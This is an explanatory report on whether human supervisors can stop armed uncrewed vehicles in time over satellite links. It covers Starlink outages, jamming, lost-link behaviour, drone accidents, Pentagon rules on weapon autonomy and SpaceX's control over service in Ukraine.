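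For ground vehicles, the surroundings affect whether a stop order arrives in time more than the satellites do. Ramírez-Arroyo and colleagues drove through and around Copenhagen for three days with terminals for Starlink and its competitor OneWeb, sending a small packet of data in each direction every two milliseconds. The table shows how often a packet took longer than half a second or never arrived.

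| Surroundings | Starlink, to the vehicle | Starlink, from the vehicle | OneWeb, to the vehicle | OneWeb, from the vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City centre | 12% | 17% | 19% | 21% |
| Suburbs | 3% | 3% | 2% | 2% |
| Forest road | 49% | 49% | 56% | 60% |

In the city, the links often failed when the vehicle turned a corner and buildings blocked its view of the satellite. On one 90-degree turn, OneWeb lost contact for more than 20 seconds, while Starlink cut in and out at intervals of about a second. A ground robot that turns a corner to approach its target could lose contact with its supervisor when the supervisor most needs to watch it.

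The city figures also show that messages to the vehicle got through more often than messages from it. A stop order is therefore more likely to arrive than the image that would prompt someone to send it. Ramírez-Arroyo and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the limited power of the vehicle's transmitter. Their tests sent enough data for high-resolution video. A stop order needs far less, but it might still not have got through when buildings or trees blocked the satellite, because the link tended to fail completely. The link should be more reliable for an aircraft or a boat on open water, which has a clearer view of the sky.

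Heavy rain weakens the signals that broadband satellites use, and can slow a link or cut it for minutes. Solar storms seem to do less harm to a stop order. *CosmicDancePro* (2026) found that during the severe storm of May 2024, Starlink's median delay in Frankfurt rose by 10 per cent and its slowest messages took up to 40 per cent longer. If a delay of a tenth of a second grew by 40 per cent, the attack drone would travel two metres further before the order reached it.

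### Two dozen boats off California

In April 2025, Starlink struggled to keep a solid connection when the US Navy tested uncrewed boats and flying drones together in California, because controlling so many vehicles used so much data. Marine Link's *Starlink Outage Exposes Pentagon’s Growing Reliance on SpaceX* (2026) carries a Reuters investigation of the tests, based on internal Navy documents and a person familiar with them. The Navy concluded in a safety report that relying on Starlink "exposed limitations under multiple-vehicle load". It also blamed Silvus radios and a Viasat network system.

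Overload can add a long delay even if nothing breaks. Suppose ten boats each send 5 megabits of video a second through a shared connection that can carry only 20. The backlog grows by 30 megabits a second. After ten seconds it is 300 megabits, which takes 15 seconds to clear, so the next picture to join the queue arrives 15 seconds late, half of the drone boat's countdown. Software can discard old pictures and put orders at the front of the queue, but the supervisor then sees less of what the boats are doing.

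In August 2025, a complete Starlink outage left two dozen uncrewed boats drifting off the California coast, out of contact with their operators, and stopped the test for almost an hour. It followed several weeks of intermittent connection problems in another series of tests. Reuters calls the outage global and says it affected millions of users, while heise online's *US drones dependent on Starlink, Ukraine seeks its own path* dates it to 18 August and places it in parts of North America.

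A longer failure had already hit Ukraine's army on 24 July 2025, when Starlink went down worldwide for two and a half hours. Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, wrote that it was down along the entire front and that crews had flown combat missions without video (Hunder, 2025, *Ukraine says Starlink's global outage hit its military communications*). Some of those crews could presumably still steer by other means. But without video a supervisor can't see the bus, so even a working stop button is of little use.

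*Starlink Outage Analysis* (2025), by the internet-monitoring company ThousandEyes, explains why having thousands of satellites didn't prevent the outage. Every region lost service at once. If some satellites had broken down, service would have failed and recovered in one region after another as they passed overhead, on a cycle of about an hour and a half. The outage also lasted longer than that cycle in every region. ThousandEyes concluded that the fault was in the central software that assigns terminals to satellites and directs traffic. Starlink's vice-president of engineering also blamed internal software.

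Komersant Ukrainian's *Starlink fails again at the frontline* (2025) reports that Starlink failed again along the whole front on the morning of 15 September and that service began to return within about an hour. There is less evidence for 2026. Outage.Report's *Is Starlink down?* logged only one incident, lasting 17 minutes, in the year to mid-November 2026. But the site relies on users' complaints, so it can easily miss a problem confined to a war zone.

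Bryan Clark, an autonomous warfare expert at the Hudson Institute think tank, told Reuters that the benefits of a cheap, commercially available service outweigh the risk of an outage disrupting future operations. He said armed forces accept the vulnerability because of "the ubiquity it provides". Clayton Swope of CSIS said that without Starlink, the US government would have no access to a global low-orbit network.

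Clark is probably right about most of what uncrewed boats do. A navy that refused to use Starlink until it was perfectly reliable would have worse contact with its boats on all the days when Starlink worked. A veto over attacks is a harder case, because the supervisor needs the link at one particular moment. The July outage lasted only about 0.03 per cent of the year, but that is more than half of the four and a half hours that a slow attack drone might spend flying to its target.

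### When somebody attacks the link

Enemies can make the satellite link fail at the worst time. On 24 February 2022, the day Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, a cyberattack hit KA-SAT, a satellite network owned by Viasat. According to Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022), several thousand customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe lost service. Viasat largely stabilised the network within hours, but many modems no longer worked with it. By 30 March the company had shipped nearly 30,000 replacement modems.

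The company says the attack did not affect the government and mobile users it managed directly, so it is not an example of a military vehicle losing its supervisor. It does show that a network can recover long before its users do, because they may need new modems. A household can install one that arrives by post, but an uncrewed boat on patrol has nobody aboard to do it.

Jamming can cut a link, or slow it by forcing stations to resend damaged messages. Hunder wrote in July 2025 that Starlink had proved resistant to jamming throughout the war in Ukraine, but heise online wrote in 2026 that Russia had reportedly been able to disrupt it extensively for about a year. An enemy has most reason to jam near the things it wants to protect, which is also where attacks take place. The share of a mission during which the link works may therefore be a poor predictor of whether it will work in the last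 minute before a strike.

When a supervisor's screen stops updating, the supervisor often can't tell whether the cause is jamming, a hill blocking the signal, a software fault or the loss of the vehicle. Finding out uses up some of the time available for a stop order to reach the vehicle.

### What a second link can and cannot do

A second network helps most when it fails for different reasons from the first. Ramírez-Arroyo and colleagues calculated that using Starlink and OneWeb together would cut outages in central Copenhagen to about 2 per cent, from between 12 and 21 per cent with either network alone. That is close to the rate expected if the two failed independently, which for messages to the vehicle is 0.12 × 0.19 ≈ 0.023, or 2.3 per cent. The two networks' satellites were in different parts of the sky, so a building that blocked one often left the other in view.

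A second terminal on the same network doesn't protect against a failure of the whole network. A second Starlink terminal would have helped a boat with a broken antenna, but not in the July outage, when the software that directs the network failed. Starlink says that its satellites can route around problems on the ground by passing data to one another by laser, and that its service kept working through a power cut across Spain and Portugal. The lasers couldn't make up for the software failure in July. ThousandEyes therefore recommends backups that do not share a control system.

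Switching to the backup network also takes time. If the drone operator's station waits ten seconds for an acknowledgement before trying the backup, the wait alone exceeds the six-second margin. Sending an order such as "forbid weapons" over both networks at once avoids this delay and does no harm.

Relays can restore contact where hills or buildings block the satellite. An aircraft circling overhead can pass messages between a ground robot and its supervisor with very little added delay. But somebody has to keep the aircraft there, and if it leaves or crashes, every vehicle that depends on it loses contact. Jamming close to the robot can also cut its link to the relay, even when the other links still work.

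Many backup links are much slower than the main link. Headquarters could use the drone boat's backup to announce a ceasefire, but not to get a photograph of a target within 30 seconds. No backup shortens the 37 seconds that people took in the bus example.

Armed forces may also find it hard to get a second network as good as the first. Tucker and Lawrence (2026), in *Ukraine is finding workarounds for Starlink. Its NATO allies want their own*, report that militaries are rushing to find alternatives because of Elon Musk's limits on Starlink. Altman (2026), in *Major Ukrainian Arms Maker Rethinking Future Reliance On Starlink*, warns that any alternative has "massive drawbacks" for use in weapons.

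### A submarine that reports every six hours

A submerged vehicle has no satellite link at all. Seawater conducts electricity, so it absorbs radio waves, and it absorbs high frequencies fastest. A rough formula for the depth at which a signal falls to about a third of its strength is

depth (metres) ≈ 250 ÷ √frequency (hertz)

The formula gives about two millimetres at the frequencies broadband satellites use, around 12 billion hertz. It is only approximate at such high frequencies, but a more exact formula would still show that the signal cannot reach a submerged submarine.

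Ghost Shark is a large uncrewed submarine that the American company Anduril builds for the Australian navy. When it announced a contract worth 1.7 billion Australian dollars, Anduril (2025) said the submarine could carry out long missions without surfacing and that its roles would include surveillance and strike, though it is unclear what weapons it might carry. Trevithick (2024), in *Everything We Just Learned About The Ghost Shark Uncrewed Submarine*, points out that it lacks the large extending masts that many similar vehicles use for communications and other purposes. Staying hidden underwater is the company's main selling point, but it conflicts with supervision because a submarine risks giving itself away each time it comes up to make contact.

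Suppose an armed uncrewed submarine raises its antenna for ten minutes every six hours. The table shows roughly how long a stop order would take to reach the submarine after three events.

| Event | Average wait | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|
| Headquarters learns of a ceasefire | 3 hours | 6 hours |
| The submarine misidentifies a ship, and headquarters decides within the ten-minute contact | 3 hours | 6 hours |
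| The submarine misidentifies a ship, and headquarters takes 20 minutes to decide | 9 hours | 12 hours |

In the last case, the submarine has dived again before headquarters decides, so the order waits for the next contact. Deciding in nine minutes instead of 20 would save six hours, but cutting the decision time further to two minutes would save only another seven minutes. The delay depends mostly on the reporting interval, and the half-second difference between satellites is irrelevant. Human decision time matters mainly because it determines whether the order can be sent during the current contact.

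If the submarine takes 20 minutes to identify a ship, approach it and fire, the chance that one of its contacts begins during those 20 minutes is 20 ÷ 360, or about one in 18. Even then, somebody has to study the report and answer before the submarine fires. Supervisors could almost never veto this submarine's attacks in time unless the navy ordered it to make contact before each one.

Making contact every hour instead of every six would cut the average delay in news of a ceasefire reaching the submarine to half an hour, but the submarine would expose itself 24 times a day instead of four. A surface boat with a satellite terminal could also relay orders to a submarine a few kilometres away by sound, which travels well in water. At about 1.5 kilometres a second, an order would take six seconds to travel nine kilometres. But the boat would have to stay close, and an enemy who saw it could guess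 where to look for the submarine.

Very low-frequency radio signals, between 3,000 and 30,000 hertz, can also reach a vehicle under tens of metres of seawater if it has a suitable antenna. From 1989 to 2004 the US Navy used a transmitter system at 76 hertz, which could reach deeper but could send only short coded messages, very slowly. "Forbid weapons" could be one of those codes. The submarine couldn't reply the same way because the transmitting antenna would be far too large for it to carry. Headquarters could therefore tell a submerged submarine about a ceasefire, but wouldn't know whether the order had arrived until the next contact. It also couldn't use this channel to detect a mistake that only the submarine's sensors had recorded.

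## What the vehicle may do when the link is lost

When a stop order can't reach a vehicle, its behavior depends on the instructions people stored in it beforehand. These must specify when the software should treat the link as lost and what the vehicle should do next.

### Counting missed messages

A vehicle can detect a failed link only when expected messages stop arriving. Typically, the control station sends a short message, called a heartbeat, at regular intervals, say once a second, even when it has no orders to give. Each valid heartbeat resets a timer on board. If the timer reaches a set limit, the software treats the link as lost and starts the stored response.

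A short limit causes false alarms. Going by the Starlink dropouts described earlier, a boat would interrupt its patrol for about one dropout in eight with a two-second limit, and about one in 37 with a five-second limit. With a 40-second limit, none of the dropouts would have interrupted the patrol.

But a long limit is dangerous for a weapon that fires unless someone vetoes it. Suppose the link fails just after the drone boat in the strait sends a target report. With a 40-second limit, the boat completes its 30-second countdown and fires before its software registers that the link is lost. The limit has to be much shorter than the countdown. It would be safer still to start the countdown only after headquarters has acknowledged the report.

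A link can also fail in only one direction. Crews send orders over a command link and receive the aircraft's data over a separate return link, according to *War zones*, a Washington Post investigation of American military drone crashes. The U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Accident Investigation* describes how a Predator carrying a Hellfire missile lost its return link over Afghanistan in July 2011. The crew's screens went blank, and hours of searching failed to find the aircraft.

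A vehicle that only counts incoming heartbeats can't detect a failed return link. The drone boat's countdown would run as usual while the watch officer received nothing from the boat. If each heartbeat includes the number of the last message the station received, the vehicle can tell whether its own messages are getting through.

### Five possible responses

The table gives the main dangers of each response.

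| Response | Aircraft | Boat | One-way attack drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | Runs low on fuel; easy to shoot down | Drifts into traffic; easy to capture | Runs out of fuel and falls with its warhead |
| Return | May hit high ground or other aircraft on the way | May collide, or lead an enemy to its port | Brings a live warhead back towards its own side |
| Continue without weapons | May cross a border or fly into air defences | Can't defend itself or anyone else | Has no attack to make but still has to come down somewhere |
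| Continue with full permission | May attack after a ceasefire or after civilians arrive | The same, possibly for days | Completes an attack its operator wanted to stop |
| Disable itself | Falls on whatever is below | Blocks a shipping lane, or an enemy tows it away | Leaves explosives on the ground |

Designers often combine these responses. The Post reports that most outages last a few seconds and that the military programs its drones to circle until the link comes back. In the worst case, they are supposed to return to their launch base. EFF, a digital-rights group, published a flight plan for the US military's RQ-7 Shadow, a small reconnaissance drone. The plan includes a "Lost-Link Holding and Ditch Point", a name that suggests planners wanted a place where the aircraft could wait and, if necessary, crash.

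These routines often work. In July 2008 a ground station lost power while its crews were flying three Predators over Afghanistan. When the power came back several minutes later, two of the aircraft were circling as programmed, but the third had disappeared. The Post also found that links had failed around the time of more than a quarter of the crashes it examined. That share doesn't measure how often the stored response fails, because the sample leaves out outages that ended harmlessly, and an aircraft may lose its link because it is already crashing.

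A single fault can both cut the link and prevent the vehicle from carrying out its lost-link response. In June 2015, leaking fuel on a Predator caught fire and damaged the aircraft's electrical system, data link and flight controls, and the engine then failed. The U.S. Air Force (2016) found that this damage prevented the aircraft from flying its lost-link route.

The best response also changes during a mission, because an aircraft can only circle until somebody restores the link if it is in the air. Air Combat Command's *MQ-9A ACCIDENT INVESTIGATION REPORT RELEASED* describes a Reaper that lost its satellite uplink just after landing in Kuwait in September 2020, veered left out of control and ran off the runway.

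Stopping is simplest for a ground vehicle, and the remotely driven Humvees in Ukraine stop automatically when they lose the link. The US Navy's test boats could safely drift when they lost Starlink, but drifting in a busy strait could cause a collision. Someone also has to deal with a vehicle that stops in the wrong place. White (2026), in *US destroyed a lost Reaper drone after hard landing in Middle East*, reports that American forces destroyed a Reaper after a forced landing in 2025, although its crew had kept control of it on the way down.

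Letting the vehicle continue with full permission preserves the most military value but removes the most human control. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that flying without a constant live link has become fairly common in Ukraine. It also describes a test in which, according to Ukrainian drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy, drones had full authority to select and strike targets without human oversight. Ukraine's government has not confirmed his claim. A drone that keeps flying without a link does not necessarily have that authority, since its operator may have chosen the target before contact ended.

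### The Fire Scout that didn't turn back

On 2 August 2010 the US Navy was testing an MQ-8B Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, from its air station at Patuxent River, Maryland. According to FlightGlobal (2010), operators lost contact about 75 minutes after take-off. The helicopter was supposed to return to base automatically, but it veered north-west and entered the restricted airspace around Washington.

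The helicopter flew about 23 miles off course. CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace* reports that it was about 40 miles from the capital. The operators then switched to another ground control station, regained the link and ordered the helicopter to land at Webster Field, which belongs to the same air station.

The Navy blamed a "software anomaly" that had let the aircraft depart from its programmed procedures. It restricted Fire Scout flights and developed a fix. According to The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010), a command apparently reached the helicopter just as it was about to start its lost-link routine, and the helicopter abandoned the routine and flew on.

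If that account is right, the link worked well enough to cancel the helicopter's emergency plan but not well enough for anyone to control it. Engineers who tested the routine only with a working link and a completely dead one could easily have missed this fault. A more cautious design would have kept the helicopter flying home until it had exchanged several messages in a row with the station.

Other precautions did work. The helicopter transmitted the code that alerts air traffic controllers to lost communications, and Navy staff stayed in touch with the civil aviation authority. Flying's *Unmanned Navy Copter Goes Rogue in D.C. Airspace* says nobody reported a conflict with a crewed aircraft.

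### Shooting down a Reaper

Eleven months earlier, on 13 September 2009, the US Air Force had lost control of a much more dangerous aircraft, an MQ-9 Reaper on a combat mission over Afghanistan. The Reaper stopped responding to its crew and stayed on a course that would take it out of the country. The Guardian, drawing on leaked military logs, reported that it was heading for Tajikistan with a full load of missiles and bombs.

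The crew repeatedly failed to regain control. The Air Force then sent an F-15E fighter from Bagram. Air & Space Forces Magazine (2010), citing a New York Times report on leaked documents, says the fighter's missile knocked out the Reaper's engine. The Reaper's controller regained the link at the last minute and deliberately steered the aircraft into a remote mountainside. The U.S. Air Force's *Reaper crashes in Afghanistan* does not mention the controller's part, but adds that there were no reports of injured civilians.

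Smithsonian magazine's *Robot airplane goes AWOL, gets shot down* calls the Reaper incident the first time a human pilot had to shoot down an errant drone. An Air Force spokesman told Harwood (2009, *USAF Shoots Down Out-of-Control Reaper Over Northern Afghanistan*) that the service would not speculate about the cause. None of these accounts explains why the aircraft kept going instead of circling or returning, so designers can't learn from this accident which fault to fix, whereas they could from the Fire Scout's.

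The Afghanistan case shows that when the link and the stored response both fail, someone has to stop the vehicle by force. This requires another weapon within reach and enough time to use it. The Air Force had both, but a navy may have neither if its drone boat is 1,500 kilometres from headquarters.

Only the crew can release a Reaper's weapons, so an aircraft that has lost its link could cross a border or crash, but it could not attack anyone on its own. The drone boat can attack without a command from a crew, so if its stored response to a lost link failed in the same way, it could continue sinking ships.

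### The American rule on lost communications

The Pentagon's rules on autonomy in weapons are in Directive 3000.09, which has had two editions. The 2012 edition, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, included a rule on lost links for semi-autonomous weapons that were part of an uncrewed vehicle. Semi-autonomous weapons attack only targets that an operator has selected. Designers had to ensure that if communications were degraded or lost, the weapon would not "autonomously select and engage" individual targets or specific target groups that an authorised human operator had not already selected. A drone could finish attacking a tank its operator had chosen, but could not look for another.

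The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) replaced that edition and dropped the sentence. The change is smaller than it seems, because a weapon that broke the old rule could still go ahead if three senior officials approved. Under the 2023 text, a semi-autonomous weapon avoids senior review only if it has no mode in which it is intended to work as an autonomous one. A drone designed to start choosing targets when its link failed would have such a mode, so it would normally need the review. However, designers no longer have an explicit instruction about what the weapon must not do when its link fails.

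Neither version of the rule would have restricted the drone boat. The 2023 edition counts a particular flotilla as a specific target group, but not a general class or type of target. A commander who permits attacks on "enemy missile boats" has therefore not selected any targets, so the drone boat is an autonomous weapon. The 2012 sentence covered only semi-autonomous weapons.

The 2012 edition also required a weapon that could not complete an engagement within the time its commander and operator intended to terminate it or "seek" more human input before continuing. The 2023 edition keeps this requirement, adds geographic, environmental and operational limits, and replaces "seek" with "obtain". This matters when the link is down, because a weapon can seek input without receiving it. Under the 2023 wording, a weapon that cannot obtain input must end the engagement.

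Losing the link does not by itself trigger this duty. If the drone boat loses contact ten hours into its patrol and then finds a missile boat inside the box, the drone boat is still within its limits on time and place. The commander can change this by making a working link one of the conditions for firing.

The 2023 definitions support the same conclusion, since they describe an "operator-supervised" weapon as one whose operators can stop an engagement before it does unacceptable damage, even if the weapon system fails. The directive lists degraded communications and jamming among the possible causes of failure (Human Rights Watch, 2023). A boat that keeps attacking when no order can reach it is hard to classify as operator-supervised, unless a person has some other way to stop it in time.

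### Losing permission quickly and regaining it slowly

A rule that takes away permission to fire must also specify when the vehicle gets it back. Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, discussed this question in an August 2026 article for the Modern War Institute. His example is a loitering munition, a weapon that circles while it looks for a target. Its datalink drops, its satellite navigation becomes unreliable and smoke obscures the view, so its software correctly reduces what it may do. Then one thing improves, such as the link coming back briefly or the weapon tracking a target steadily for a few seconds. If the software treats recovery as the reverse of failure, it restores full permission at once.

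Oktenli proposes that weapons should "contract immediately, but recover deliberately". When a required condition fails, the weapon immediately loses the permissions that depend on that condition. To regain them, it needs evidence that lasts, confirmation from an independent source, new approval from an operator, or some combination of these.

A household thermostat uses the same principle. If it turned the heating on below 20 degrees and off above 20, it would switch constantly whenever the room was at about 20 degrees. Engineers prevent this with a gap between the two thresholds, called hysteresis. Oktenli calls the equivalent switching in a weapon "permission flapping".

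The proposal has four parts:

1. Before the weapon enters service, its developers list what must be true for each kind of action, such as navigating, tracking a target or attacking it.
2. They write separate rules for losing and regaining each permission.
3. They tie a regained permission to the evidence that justified it, so that it lapses if, for example, the target track changes before the weapon fires.
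4. Testers attack the recovery rule itself, and record what the weapon is permitted to do from moment to moment.

Oktenli argues that this fits Directive 3000.09 and that the Pentagon already requires most of the elements, including tests under electronic attack. The Pentagon's procedures do not yet explicitly make the permission state over time a standard measurement. Oktenli sets no universal waiting time because a short-range defence against a mass attack needs to recover faster than a munition loitering near civilians.

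### The drone boat with an unreliable link

Suppose the navy's drone boat loses permission to fire after five seconds without a heartbeat. One version regains it as soon as a heartbeat arrives. The other follows Oktenli's principle, using rules invented for this example. It regains permission only after 60 seconds of uninterrupted contact and the commander's approval. It must then report any target again and start a new countdown.

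| Seconds | Link | Boat with instant recovery | Boat with slow recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Fails | May still fire | May still fire |
| 5 | Down | Loses permission | Loses permission |
| 40 | Down | Mistakes a fishing boat for a missile boat | Makes the same mistake |
| 60 | Returns | Regains permission, reports the target, starts the countdown | Reports the target, weapons still locked |
| 63 | Fails | Countdown continues | Weapons locked |
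| 68 | Down | Loses permission again | Weapons locked |
| 95 | Returns for two seconds | Regains permission and fires | Weapons locked |
| 150 | Returns and stays up | Already fired | Begins timing the contact |
| 210 | Up | Already fired | Asks the commander for permission |

With instant recovery, the boat fires without breaking any of its rules, because 35 seconds have passed without a stop order. But the watch officer had only three seconds of contact to receive the report and a picture.

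Even a quick decision might not have saved the fishing boat. If the officer had pressed "stop" at 80 seconds, the station would have had to keep sending the order until the link returned. A heartbeat could have reached the vehicle just before the order did, restoring its permission and letting it fire. As in the Fire Scout accident, one message arriving at the wrong moment would have changed what the vehicle did without giving anyone control of it.

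With slow recovery, the officer has had a minute of steady contact by the time the boat sends its request for permission. That should be long enough to receive the picture and see the nets. The delay would be dangerous if the vessel really were an enemy, since a missile boat at 40 knots covers more than four kilometres in 210 seconds.

The difference grows if the link keeps dropping out. With ten seconds of contact in every minute, the boat with instant recovery is allowed to fire for about 15 seconds of each minute, including the five before its timer runs out. The boat with slow recovery is not allowed to fire at all.

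### Jamming as protection

The main objection to withdrawing a weapon's permission when its link or sensors degrade is that an enemy who knows the rule can jam the weapon continuously and create a safe zone.

Oktenli replies that leaving the permissions unchanged doesn't defeat the jamming, and "simply converts uncertainty into permission". Designers should decide before the mission what the vehicle can still usefully do without the link. It may lose permission to attack but still navigate, observe, track a target, change position, relay data or go home. The enemy would then be safe from that vehicle's weapons, but the vehicle could still find them.

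For the drone boat, this answer is useful if the jamming covers only part of the strait. The boat could keep its weapons locked and follow a missile boat, then sail to where its link works and report the missile boat's position. At 20 knots, it would need about 12 minutes to cover 7.5 kilometres, half the width of its patrol box. Headquarters could then send an aircraft. If the jamming covers the whole box, the report may arrive too late to be useful. The jamming then protects the enemy, and a navy that accepts the rule has to accept that some enemies will escape.

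Oktenli would allow one exception that narrows the safe zone, under which some classes of target could remain open to attack if several independent sensors on the weapon agreed about them. This might suit a missile already flying towards a ship. On the drone boat, the exception would permit attacks that nobody could veto. If a fishing boat had the size and speed of a missile boat, the radar and camera could both lead the software to misidentify it.

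Oktenli's reply is also stronger for damaged sensors than for a lost link. Smoke in front of the camera makes the boat worse at recognising a missile boat, whereas a failed satellite connection removes the person who could correct the boat but doesn't affect the camera. Anyone who thinks people control the attack through a veto should therefore want the boat to stop attacking when the link fails. A commander who thinks control comes from orders given before launch could let it continue without contradicting that view, provided those orders were good enough without a veto.

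## Whether the satellite operator can overrule the commander

Many armed forces rent their satellite links from a private company, and some rely on a service that a foreign government pays for, so somebody outside the chain of command can decide whether a commander's orders reach the vehicle. If the satellite operator cuts the link, the vehicle follows the same stored instructions as it would if a storm had cut it.

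A satellite operator has three main powers over its customers:

- **Refusing service in an area.** If the network doesn't cover the strait, the drone boat has no link there, and neither does anyone else.
- **Cutting off particular terminals.** The drone boat loses its link while the fishing boats around it stay online.
- **Changing the price or terms.** The navy has to pay more, or may no longer use the link for weapons.

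None of these lets the operator command the vehicle. If the navy encrypts and authenticates its messages with its own keys, the operator can delay or drop an order but can't read or forge one. It could therefore block a watch officer's order forbidding the use of weapons, but couldn't issue that order itself.

### Crimea and Kherson in 2022

Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, said in 2023 that the company had refused an emergency request to activate Starlink as far as Sevastopol, a port in occupied Crimea. He assumed Ukraine wanted to sink the Russian fleet there and thought agreeing would make SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. Such attacks rely on uncrewed boats. In RUSI's *Musk ordered shutdown of Starlink satellite service in Ukraine* (2025), RUSI researcher Sidharth Kaushal says Starlink antennas help operators guide these boats and classify targets on video.

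Musk said Starlink had never been on near Sevastopol. In July 2025, Reuters reported that SpaceX had switched off service elsewhere that Ukrainian troops were already using. Three unnamed people said Musk told a senior engineer to shut down coverage near Beryslav, where Ukrainian forces were trying to encircle Russian troops, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Musk ordered Starlink shutdown during Ukraine's 2022 Kherson counteroffensive, Reuters reports*. RBC-Ukraine dates the order to September 2022 and says staff deactivated at least a hundred terminals. Surveillance drones lost their connection, as did long-range artillery units that used it for aiming, according to Semafor's *Musk reportedly limited Ukraine’s Starlink access during 2022 counteroffensive* (2025).

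Euromaidan Press' *Musk orders Starlink shutdown near Kherson in 2022* attributes the order to fear of nuclear escalation. The report relies on unnamed sources, and Charter 97's *Reuters* (2025) notes that it contradicts Musk's earlier statements. But in both cases SpaceX, rather than Kyiv, decided where Starlink worked. The Kherson shutdown, if it happened as described, was worse for supervision, because a shutdown during an operation cuts off vehicles that are already out. A commander who knows beforehand that an area has no coverage can plan around it or not send the vehicles.

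### Blocking Russia's terminals

Russian forces also used Starlink in Ukraine, without SpaceX's permission. TechSpot reports that thousands of their terminals were smuggled through Central Asia. In January 2026 they began putting large numbers of terminals on drones, which let them threaten supply lines farther behind the front, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russia's Quest to Intensify the Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign*. DroneXL's *LUCAS Drone’s Starlink Terminal Alarms Russian Military Analysts* says that Russian drones with these terminals hit a moving passenger train that month, killing five people, and that the attack prompted SpaceX to act.

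SpaceX couldn't cut off Starlink along the whole front line, because Ukrainian troops depended on it too. Ukraine and SpaceX worked on a "white list" of Ukrainian terminals so that the company could disconnect only the Russian ones (The Washington Times, 2026). On 1 February, Musk wrote that the steps against unauthorised Russian use seemed to have worked.

Meduza's *Russia was never supposed to have Starlink* (2026) suggests why this took so long. Ukraine had many more unverified terminals than Russia, and in February 2024 its digital minister had said a cut-off in frontline areas could be "catastrophic" for Ukraine's own drones.

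The block hurt Russian forces. TWZ's *Russian Forces In Ukraine Scramble To Overcome Musk’s Starlink Restrictions* describes them urgently trying to fill gaps in their communications. A source in Ukraine's General Staff said they also made fewer assaults in some areas, according to bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine says Russian frontline activity drops after Starlink terminals blocked* (2026), though that is one side's account. A list of approved terminals cuts off fewer uninvolved users than a regional shutdown, and it also lets whoever controls the list disconnect a single vehicle.

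### Starlink, Starshield and a speed limit

On 1 March 2026, Russian analysts pointed out what looked like a Starlink antenna on an American LUCAS attack drone. Musk replied that using a commercial terminal on a weapon broke Starlink's terms of service, and that SpaceX shut down any such use it found. He added that Starshield was a separate network, operated by the US government and "not under SpaceX control".

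Defense News' *What is Starshield, SpaceX's military version of Starlink?* (2026) explains that Starshield's communications service has its own terminals and stronger encryption but relies on the Starlink satellites. The government may have the right to decide who uses Starshield while SpaceX's engineers can still limit it in practice.

Ukraine's Starshield service was restricted in October 2026. On the night of 13 October, terminals on fast-moving vehicles and drones began losing their connection. This happened without warning and troops had to cancel combat missions, according to The Record's *Ukraine says Elon Musk's Starshield service restored after restrictions disrupted drone missions*. By 15 October the terminals worked again, but only at speeds of up to 160 kilometres an hour.

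Accounts of who gave the order conflict:

- Two US officials and a Western official told Reuters that it came from inside the White House (The Straits Times' *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (2026)).
- The White House spoke of a "technical malfunction", according to h.ua's *White House ordered limits on SpaceX Starshield service for Ukraine, sources say* (2026).
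- Musk said that the US military or the president sets any limits. President Trump and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, both denied ordering this one (EconoTimes' *Trump Says Starshield Is “Back” in Ukraine After Reported Service Limits* (2026)).
- Sources told the Wall Street Journal that Musk ordered it. They disagreed about whether Musk had discussed it with Trump first, according to Meduza's *Did Trump know Musk was about to restrict Ukraine’s military Starlink service?* (2026). CBS News' *Musk chose to restrict Ukraine's access to SpaceX satellite network, sources say* also traces the limits to a decision by Musk.

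Ukraine's defence ministry said on 24 October that the limits were gone (Ravid, 2026, *Speed restrictions on Musk's Starlink lifted in Ukraine, defense ministry says*). Ukrainian units recorded a new cap from 9 November. Defence ministry sources said it applied over the front line and occupied territory but not over land that Ukraine held (YAC News, 2026, *Militaries' reliance on SpaceX leaves wartime communications in one company's hands*). President Volodymyr Zelensky said SpaceX had told the ministry that the trouble was technical, but SpaceX told Axios that this account was false. On 24 November Zelensky said the limits were still in place (The New Voice of Ukraine, *SpaceX still restricting Starshield for Ukrainian forces, undermining air defense*). Two days later he told the BBC that responsibility was "technically SpaceX" but politically unclear.

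A speed limit affects some vehicles much more than others. A boat at 40 knots (74 km/h) would keep its link. The attack drone in the earlier bus example was flying at 180 km/h, so its operator would have lost the video and the ability to turn it away. Flying slowly enough to keep the link would have made the drone easier to shoot down.

### The price of a LUCAS connection

SpaceX's power over price became an issue during the American war with Iran. *Pentagon spars with SpaceX over Starlink price hike during Iran war* (Jeans, 2026), a Reuters report based on unnamed sources and Pentagon documents, says that SpaceX executives raised the matter within weeks of the first strikes. They argued that the military was paying about $5,000 per terminal for a service worth closer to $25,000, because LUCAS drones used the link as aircraft do. Pentagon officials objected that the higher price was a monthly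 fee for aircraft, whereas a LUCAS drone needs its connection for only minutes or hours. The Pentagon was increasing its strikes at the time and eventually agreed to pay the higher price.

Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the report's claims were "simply not based in reality". IBTimes UK's *'It's a Direct Violation of Terms of Service'* instead reports that the price rose after a drone manufacturer broke the commercial terms of service. TWZ's *Cost To Link LUCAS Kamikaze Drones To Starlink Highlights Pentagon’s Ever-Growing Dependence* similarly attributes the increase to a switch from Starlink to Starshield.

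If the drone costs $35,000, as TWZ reports, the higher fee would raise the cost of each attack from $40,000 to $60,000. The Pentagon could afford that, since a Tomahawk cruise missile costs $2 million or more. But a buyer that needs the link for imminent strikes can't easily refuse to pay. TWZ notes that nobody outside the talks knows what SpaceX would have done if the Pentagon had refused.

### What cutting the link stops

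If the satellite operator cuts the link to a vehicle, the commander can no longer stop it. The vehicle then stops or continues depending on how its designers and commanders set it up.

| How the vehicle is set up | What the commander loses | What happens to the attack |
|---|---|---|
| A person steers and fires | All control | It can't go ahead |
| It attacks only if a person approves | The power to approve | It can't go ahead |
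| It attacks unless stopped, but locks its weapons without a link | The veto | It stops once the software registers the loss |
| It attacks unless stopped, with or without a link | The veto | It goes ahead |
| It flies to fixed coordinates | The power to divert it | It goes ahead |

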